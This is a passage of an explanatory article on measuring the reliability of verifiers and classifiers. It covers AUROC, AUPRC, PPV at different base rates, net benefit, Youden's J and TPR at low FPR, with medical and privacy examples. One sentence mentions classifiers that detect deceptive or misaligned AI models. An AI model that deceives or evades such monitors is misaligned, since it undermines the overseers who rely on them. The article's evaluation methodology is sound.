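- Which verdict counts as positive, and what counts as a right output. At an FPR of 10%, 15% of the running verifier's approvals are correct and so are 99.7% of its rejections. Either figure could appear in a paper as its "precision".
- The share of right outputs in the test set, and the share expected in use, with the source of that estimate.
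- The threshold, and the data that the developer used to choose it. If those data include the test set, the measured FPR will probably be too low.
- The TPR and FPR at that threshold, as counts with confidence intervals. An FPR of 0% could mean none of 50 wrong outputs or none of 5,000.
- The generator and the difficulty of the problems, because both rates depend on them.
- The PPV at several base rates, including the expected one.
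- The result of any audit of approvals, with the sample size. Only an audit measures the PPV in use directly.
- The AUROC, described as a measure of ranking.

Suppose a developer writes, "The verifier is reliable, with an AUROC of 0.95." Here is a fuller version for the verifier in our running example. The sample sizes and the audit are invented.

> A positive is an output that the verifier approves as correct. We chose the verifier's threshold on separate data, then tested it on 5,000 correct and 5,000 wrong outputs from the generator we plan to use. It approved 2,500 of the correct outputs (TPR 50%, 95% interval 49% to 51%) and 50 of the wrong ones (FPR 1.0%, interval 0.74% to 1.32%). We expect about 2% of outputs to be correct in use, because people found 40 correct ones in a random sample of 2,000 (interval 1.5% to 2.7%). At that base rate, about half of the approved outputs should be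 correct. In a pilot, 52 of 100 randomly chosen approvals were correct (interval 42% to 62%). The AUROC, which measures only how well the scores rank correct outputs above wrong ones, is 0.95.

| Share of outputs that are right | PPV | PPV across the FPR's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 16% to 25% |
| 1% | 34% | 28% to 40% |
| 2% | 50.5% | 44% to 58% |
| 5% | 72% | 67% to 78% |
| 10% | 85% | 81% to 88% |

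The new version shows that the verifier misses half of the correct outputs and that half of its approvals are wrong, which the word "reliable" hid. A reader with a different base rate can find the nearest row or put that base rate and the two rates into the PPV formula.

### The dispute over AUPRC

Some researchers would replace AUROC with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots PPV against TPR over all thresholds. The area is the average of the PPVs we get by setting the threshold to each correct output's score in turn. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

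The next table compares the verifier from the running example with A and B, the two pass/fail verifiers from earlier. A approves 90% of right outputs and no wrong ones, and B approves all right outputs and 10% of wrong ones.

| Verifier | AUROC | AUPRC if half the outputs are right | AUPRC if 2% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Running example | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.17 |

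AUPRC distinguishes three verifiers that AUROC doesn't, but the differences are small on a balanced test set. AUPRC also depends on the base rate. The running verifier's AUPRC is 0.95 on a balanced set, but it falls to 0.51 when 2% of outputs are right and to 0.13 when 0.1% are.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued for using precision-recall plots when positives are rare. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. The ROC curve was the same in both cases and included a point with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 16%. At that point, the classifier produced 160 false positives in the balanced set and 1,600 in the other, so the PPV fell from about 76% to 24%.

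They also reran five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate genes. One test set had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates from a worm's genome. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of 0.054, while another had an AUROC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106. Anyone choosing by AUROC would have picked the first program, although its average PPV was about half that of the second.

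Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve leaves out nothing readers need, because they can calculate the PPV from a point on the curve and the base rate. In their simulations, the same point gave a PPV of 87% with nine negatives per positive and 39% with 99. They attribute the difference to the dataset, not the classifier. They also tried to remove the effect of the base rate from AUPRC by subtracting the AUPRC of a random ranking, by dividing by it, and by rescaling. None of these methods removed the effect, because it depends on the shape of the curve. In the table above, moving from a balanced set to a base rate of 2% cuts B's AUPRC by 81% and A's by 6%.

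Calculating the PPV is easy, but a reader has to know that it is needed and find a base rate to use. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that many readers of an ROC plot won't do this. Stating the PPV at the expected base rate solves the problem, whether the report uses an ROC plot or a precision-recall plot.

AUROC also has a weakness that AUPRC lacks. When Richardson and colleagues padded a real dataset with copies of its lowest-scoring negative, AUROC rose and AUPRC stayed the same. Suppose someone adds 88,200 blank answers to the running example's 10,000 outputs, and all of them score below every right output. The AUROC rises from 0.95 to 0.995, and the FPR at the loosest threshold falls from 10% to 1%, but the verifier approves the same 170 right outputs and 980 wrong ones. Richardson and colleagues reasonably say that the higher AUROC reflects an easier problem, but a report should still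 explain where the wrong outputs came from.

### Which mistakes each area counts most

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove how the two areas differ. Both can be written as averages over thresholds set at the scores of the right outputs:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / approval rate)

Dividing by the approval rate gives more weight to false positives at strict thresholds, where the verifier approves few outputs. The earlier example of seven outputs shows the effect. The right ones scored 9, 7 and 4, and the wrong ones 8, 5, 3 and 1. The AUROC is 0.75 and the AUPRC is 0.76.

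| Correction to the ranking | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Swap the wrong output at 8 with the right one at 7 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Swap the wrong output at 5 with the right one at 4 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Correcting a ranking mistake raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the mistake is, but raises AUPRC more if the mistake is near the top. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare positives are. They recommend AUROC when the use is unknown or when missing a positive is the worse error, and AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed positives and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests.

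A developer who ships approved outputs unchecked is in much the same position as that laboratory. For this use, McDermott and colleagues' advice agrees with Saito and Rehmsmeier's, though for a different reason. The same advice would be bad for a researcher who must find every right output, because B is better for that purpose despite its much lower AUPRC.

AUPRC can also favor groups with a higher base rate. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, and repeatedly made whichever change raised the overall AUPRC most. The ranking improved mainly in the 5% group, and in one version of the simulation it got worse in the 1% group. On four real datasets, the bias grew with the gap between the groups' base rates, though the results were mixed when the rates were similar. By the same logic, a developer who tunes a verifier by AUPRC on a mixture of problems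 may improve it mainly on the easy ones, where more outputs are right.

A literature review found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is the better measure for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source and 135 cited only sources that don't make the claim. The most commonly cited source was a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which recommended precision-recall curves but not the area under them. A curve shows the PPV at each TPR, whereas the area averages those PPVs into a single number.

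Much of this dispute comes from treating two tasks as one. AUROC is a sensible default for choosing between scorers on the same outputs, though AUPRC or partial AUROC is better if only the highest scores will matter. None of these metrics is enough to predict what fraction of approved outputs will be correct. Even on a test set with the right base rate of 2%, the verifier in the running example has an AUPRC of 0.51, while its PPV is 15%, 50.5% or 82%, depending on the threshold.

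### Calibration and net benefit

Medical statisticians have also studied which measures help people decide whether to use a model. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 measures for models that estimate a patient's probability of having or developing a disease. The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same four essentials:

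- AUROC
- a calibration plot, which compares the estimated probabilities with how often the disease occurs
- a measure of usefulness, such as net benefit
- a plot of the estimated probabilities for people with and without the disease

Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC isn't misleading when a disease is rare, because it is meant to measure only ranking. For the same reason, they say, even a very high AUROC can't show that a model is useful. Dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but even the patients at highest risk would then be told that they don't need treatment.

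The ADNEX model, for example, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, it had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

Net benefit counts the right approvals and subtracts the wrong ones, weighted by their cost. If t is the probability that an output must have before approving it is worthwhile, then

net benefit = (right approvals − wrong approvals × t / (1 − t)) / all outputs

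The weight t / (1 − t) is the harm of a wrong approval divided by the harm of missing a right output, as in the earlier cost rule. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 outputs for the verifier in the running example, on a scale where approving nothing scores zero.

| FPR | Wrong approval costs a ninth as much | Equal costs | Nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | −810 | −8,650 |
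| 1% | 89 | 2 | −782 |
| 0.1% | 43 | 34 | −46 |

If a wrong approval and a wrong rejection are equally bad, using the loosest threshold is much worse than rejecting everything without a verifier. If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, all three thresholds are too loose.

Net benefit can also show that a model with a high AUROC adds little. Doctors using ADNEX usually recommend more extensive surgery when the predicted chance of cancer is above 10%. At that threshold, the model flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without. Its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman the extensive surgery. Operating on everyone scores almost as high because nearly half of the women had cancer and, at a 10% threshold, a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as unnecessary surgery.

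Van Calster and colleagues treat PPV as optional, partly because it can fall when a model improves. Correcting ADNEX's underestimates made its probabilities more accurate but lowered its PPV at the 10% threshold. Presumably, more women crossed the threshold, including some at fairly low risk who were still worth treating.

That is a good reason not to choose a model by its PPV alone. But PPV deserves more prominence in a report on a verifier. A doctor can see a patient's estimated probability, while the user of a verifier often sees only an approval and needs to know how likely it is to be right. Van Calster and colleagues themselves call PPV more clinically relevant than the TPR. The developer of a general-purpose verifier may not know how much harm mistakes will do to its users, so it is most practical to publish the counts and let users calculate the net benefit from their own estimates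 of that harm.

### TPR at a fixed low FPR

Another proposal comes from research on membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first is a serious threat to privacy.

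They found a similar problem in a real attack, which classifies a record as training data if the model predicts it unusually well. The attack was right 60% of the time overall on an image classifier, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training data. Its TPR was zero at an FPR of 0.1%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On linear axes, all FPRs below 0.1% are squeezed into a thousandth of the plot's width. A logarithmic axis gives each factor of ten the same width, so readers can see the TPR at strict thresholds.

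Privacy researchers have largely adopted this practice. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes low FPRs as the conventional focus and reports AUROC only as a supplement, and *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares attacks by their TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. In 2025, some people working on AI alignment called for the same standard for classifiers that detect deceptive or otherwise misaligned models. The behavior these classifiers are meant to detect may be very rare, and some of them already have AUROCs of about 0.99, which leaves little room to show an improvement.

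The true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR) is a better headline figure than AUROC because dividing the TPR by the FPR gives a likelihood ratio, which a reader can combine with any base rate to get the PPV. The example verifier has a ratio of 222 at an FPR of 0.1%, so its PPV is 82% when 2% of outputs are right, but only 2% when one in 10,000 is right. Carlini and colleagues prefer the TPR at a low FPR to precision because an attacker often doesn't know what share of the candidate records were in the training data.

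However, an FPR of 0.1% is only a convention. It is stricter than many users need at a base rate of 10% and far too loose at one in 10,000. Van Calster and colleagues make a similar objection to any fixed minimum for sensitivity or specificity, since the right value depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does. Measuring such a low FPR also takes thousands of wrong outputs. A report can include results at this FPR for comparison with other papers, but it still needs to give the rates at the threshold people will use.

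### Youden's J

Youden's J is the TPR minus the FPR. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend using it to choose a language-model judge, usually in the form of balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2 and ranks judges in the same order. They have in mind judges that measure how often different models do something, such as break a safety rule. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the true difference between models. If two models' true rates differ by 10 percentage points, a judge with a J of 0.6 will on average report a difference of 6 points.

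AUROC is a poor guide to how much one can trust an approval. These figures are for the verifier in the running example, at a base rate of 2%.

| FPR | TPR | Youden's J | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 0.75 | 15% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.49 | 50.5% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 0.22 | 82% |

J is higher at the threshold with a PPV of 15% than at the one with a PPV of 50.5%. The highest J on this verifier's curve is 0.755, at an FPR of 12%, where the PPV is 13%. Choosing that threshold makes sense only if missing a right output is 49 times as bad as approving a wrong one. In general, maximising J means setting the required probability equal to the base rate, which Van Calster and colleagues call inconsistent with decision theory.

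Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with a higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision. In one of their examples, 8.3% of outputs broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of these with a precision of 32%, and the other caught 57% with a precision of 41%. The first judge has the higher Youden's J (0.61, against 0.49) despite its lower precision.

Even for comparing models, J alone does not determine how many outputs are needed. A judge with a higher FPR gives more false positives, and random variation in their number can hide a real difference between models. The number of outputs needed to detect a small difference is roughly proportional to q(1 − q) / J², where q is the share of outputs that get a positive verdict. By this formula, the two judges in the example need almost the same number of outputs. The running verifier would need more than twice as many at an FPR of 10% as at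 1%, although its J is higher at 10%.

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons, in which choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But they drew each judge's TPR and FPR at random from 0 to 1, so many of the judges were close to guessing or worse. Real candidates are probably more alike, and the advantage of balanced accuracy could be larger or smaller among them.

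J is still worth reporting because it can show whether corrected judge scores support a comparison between models. For this purpose, Fiedler suggests publishing it separately for each model the judge assesses.

### A competition scored by PPV

RARE25, a recent competition to detect early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, used PPV as its main measure (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*). In this condition, acid reflux changes the lining of the gullet and raises the risk of cancer. The organisers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 90% of the images with early cancer, then calculated its PPV with 100 normal images for each cancerous one.

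Eleven teams submitted a final entry, and none reached a PPV of 4%. The winning detector, from the German Cancer Research Center, had an AUROC of 0.920 and a PPV of 3.5%, so 27 out of 28 of its flags were false. Flagging images at random would have given a PPV of about 1%.

On the full test set, where 12% of the images showed cancer, the same detector had a PPV of 32%. Both figures imply an FPR of roughly 25%. The normal curves from the running example, with equal spread and an AUROC of 0.92, would also have predicted the PPV well, giving 3.6% at the competition's base rate.

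Teams that relied on their own validation data would have expected much better results. One South Korean team measured an average PPV of 25% at the same TPR, on data in which about 5% of images showed cancer. Converting that figure to the competition's base rate gives about 6%, so the base rate explains most of the difference between the team's 25% and the final scores.

The competition's measure is useful because it fixes both the TPR that doctors want and the base rate they will encounter. At the same base rate, a team from the University of Tokyo would have won if entries had been ranked by AUPRC instead. The PPV ranking is uncertain, since the official winner came first in only 60% of the resampled test sets.

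### PPV depends on the setting

The winning detector had a PPV of 3.5% or 32%, depending on the mix of images. One could argue that PPV therefore describes the setting rather than the verifier, and doesn't belong in the verifier's evaluation. Collot and colleagues reject precision for choosing judges partly for this reason.

The objection is a good reason not to rank verifiers by PPVs from different test sets or quote a PPV without its base rate. But users who act on approvals need to know how often an approval will be right in their own setting. No single PPV fits every setting, so a table of PPVs over a range of base rates is more useful to them.

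An evaluation that leaves out PPV still depends on the setting, because the TPR and FPR also change with the generator, the difficulty of the problems and the age of the material. A developer who doesn't know where people will use a verifier can still state the break-even base rate, below which most of its approvals are wrong. For the verifier in the running example, at an FPR of 1%, that rate is about 2%.

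### Reading a paper that gives only an AUROC

If the verifier only passes or fails each output, its AUROC fixes the difference between its two rates:

TPR − FPR = 2 × AUROC − 1

If a verifier only approves or rejects, an AUROC of 0.95 means that its TPR is 90 percentage points higher than its FPR. The FPR is therefore at most 10%, and the TPR is at least 90%. At a base rate of 2%, the PPV could be anywhere from about 17% to 100%.

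If the verifier gives scores, the AUROC guarantees only that some threshold reaches that minimum of 17%, and the paper may have used a different threshold. A threshold low enough to approve everything has a PPV equal to the base rate, whatever the AUROC. Readers can estimate the PPV roughly by assuming that the scores follow normal curves. This estimate was close for RARE25, but it put two methods in the wrong order in Zhang and colleagues' tests of model copying.

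If the paper plots the ROC curve, a reader can also pick a point and divide its height (the TPR) by its distance from the left edge (the FPR) to get the likelihood ratio. A point with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 2% has a likelihood ratio of 30, which gives a PPV of 38% at a base rate of 2%. If the paper gives precision, recall and the test set's base rate, a reader can calculate the FPR with the earlier formula for working backwards from a PPV. For example, a RARE25 team from the University of York reported a precision of 78% and a recall of 66% on its own validation images, of which about 5% showed cancer, so its FPR was about 1%. If the recall and FPR had stayed the same, its precision at that threshold would have been about 39% with 100 normal images for each cancerous one.

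If the paper has none of these details, the most useful figures to request from the authors are the numbers of right and wrong outputs that the verifier approved and rejected at their recommended threshold. Readers can also ask how they chose that threshold, how they collected the wrong outputs, and what the AUROC is among answers to the same problem. With a file containing the score and label of every test output, readers could work out several of these answers themselves. Van Calster and colleagues published such a file for ADNEX, with the estimated probability and the outcome for each of the 894 women, so anyone can choose a threshold, count the errors and recalculate the PPV for their own base rate.
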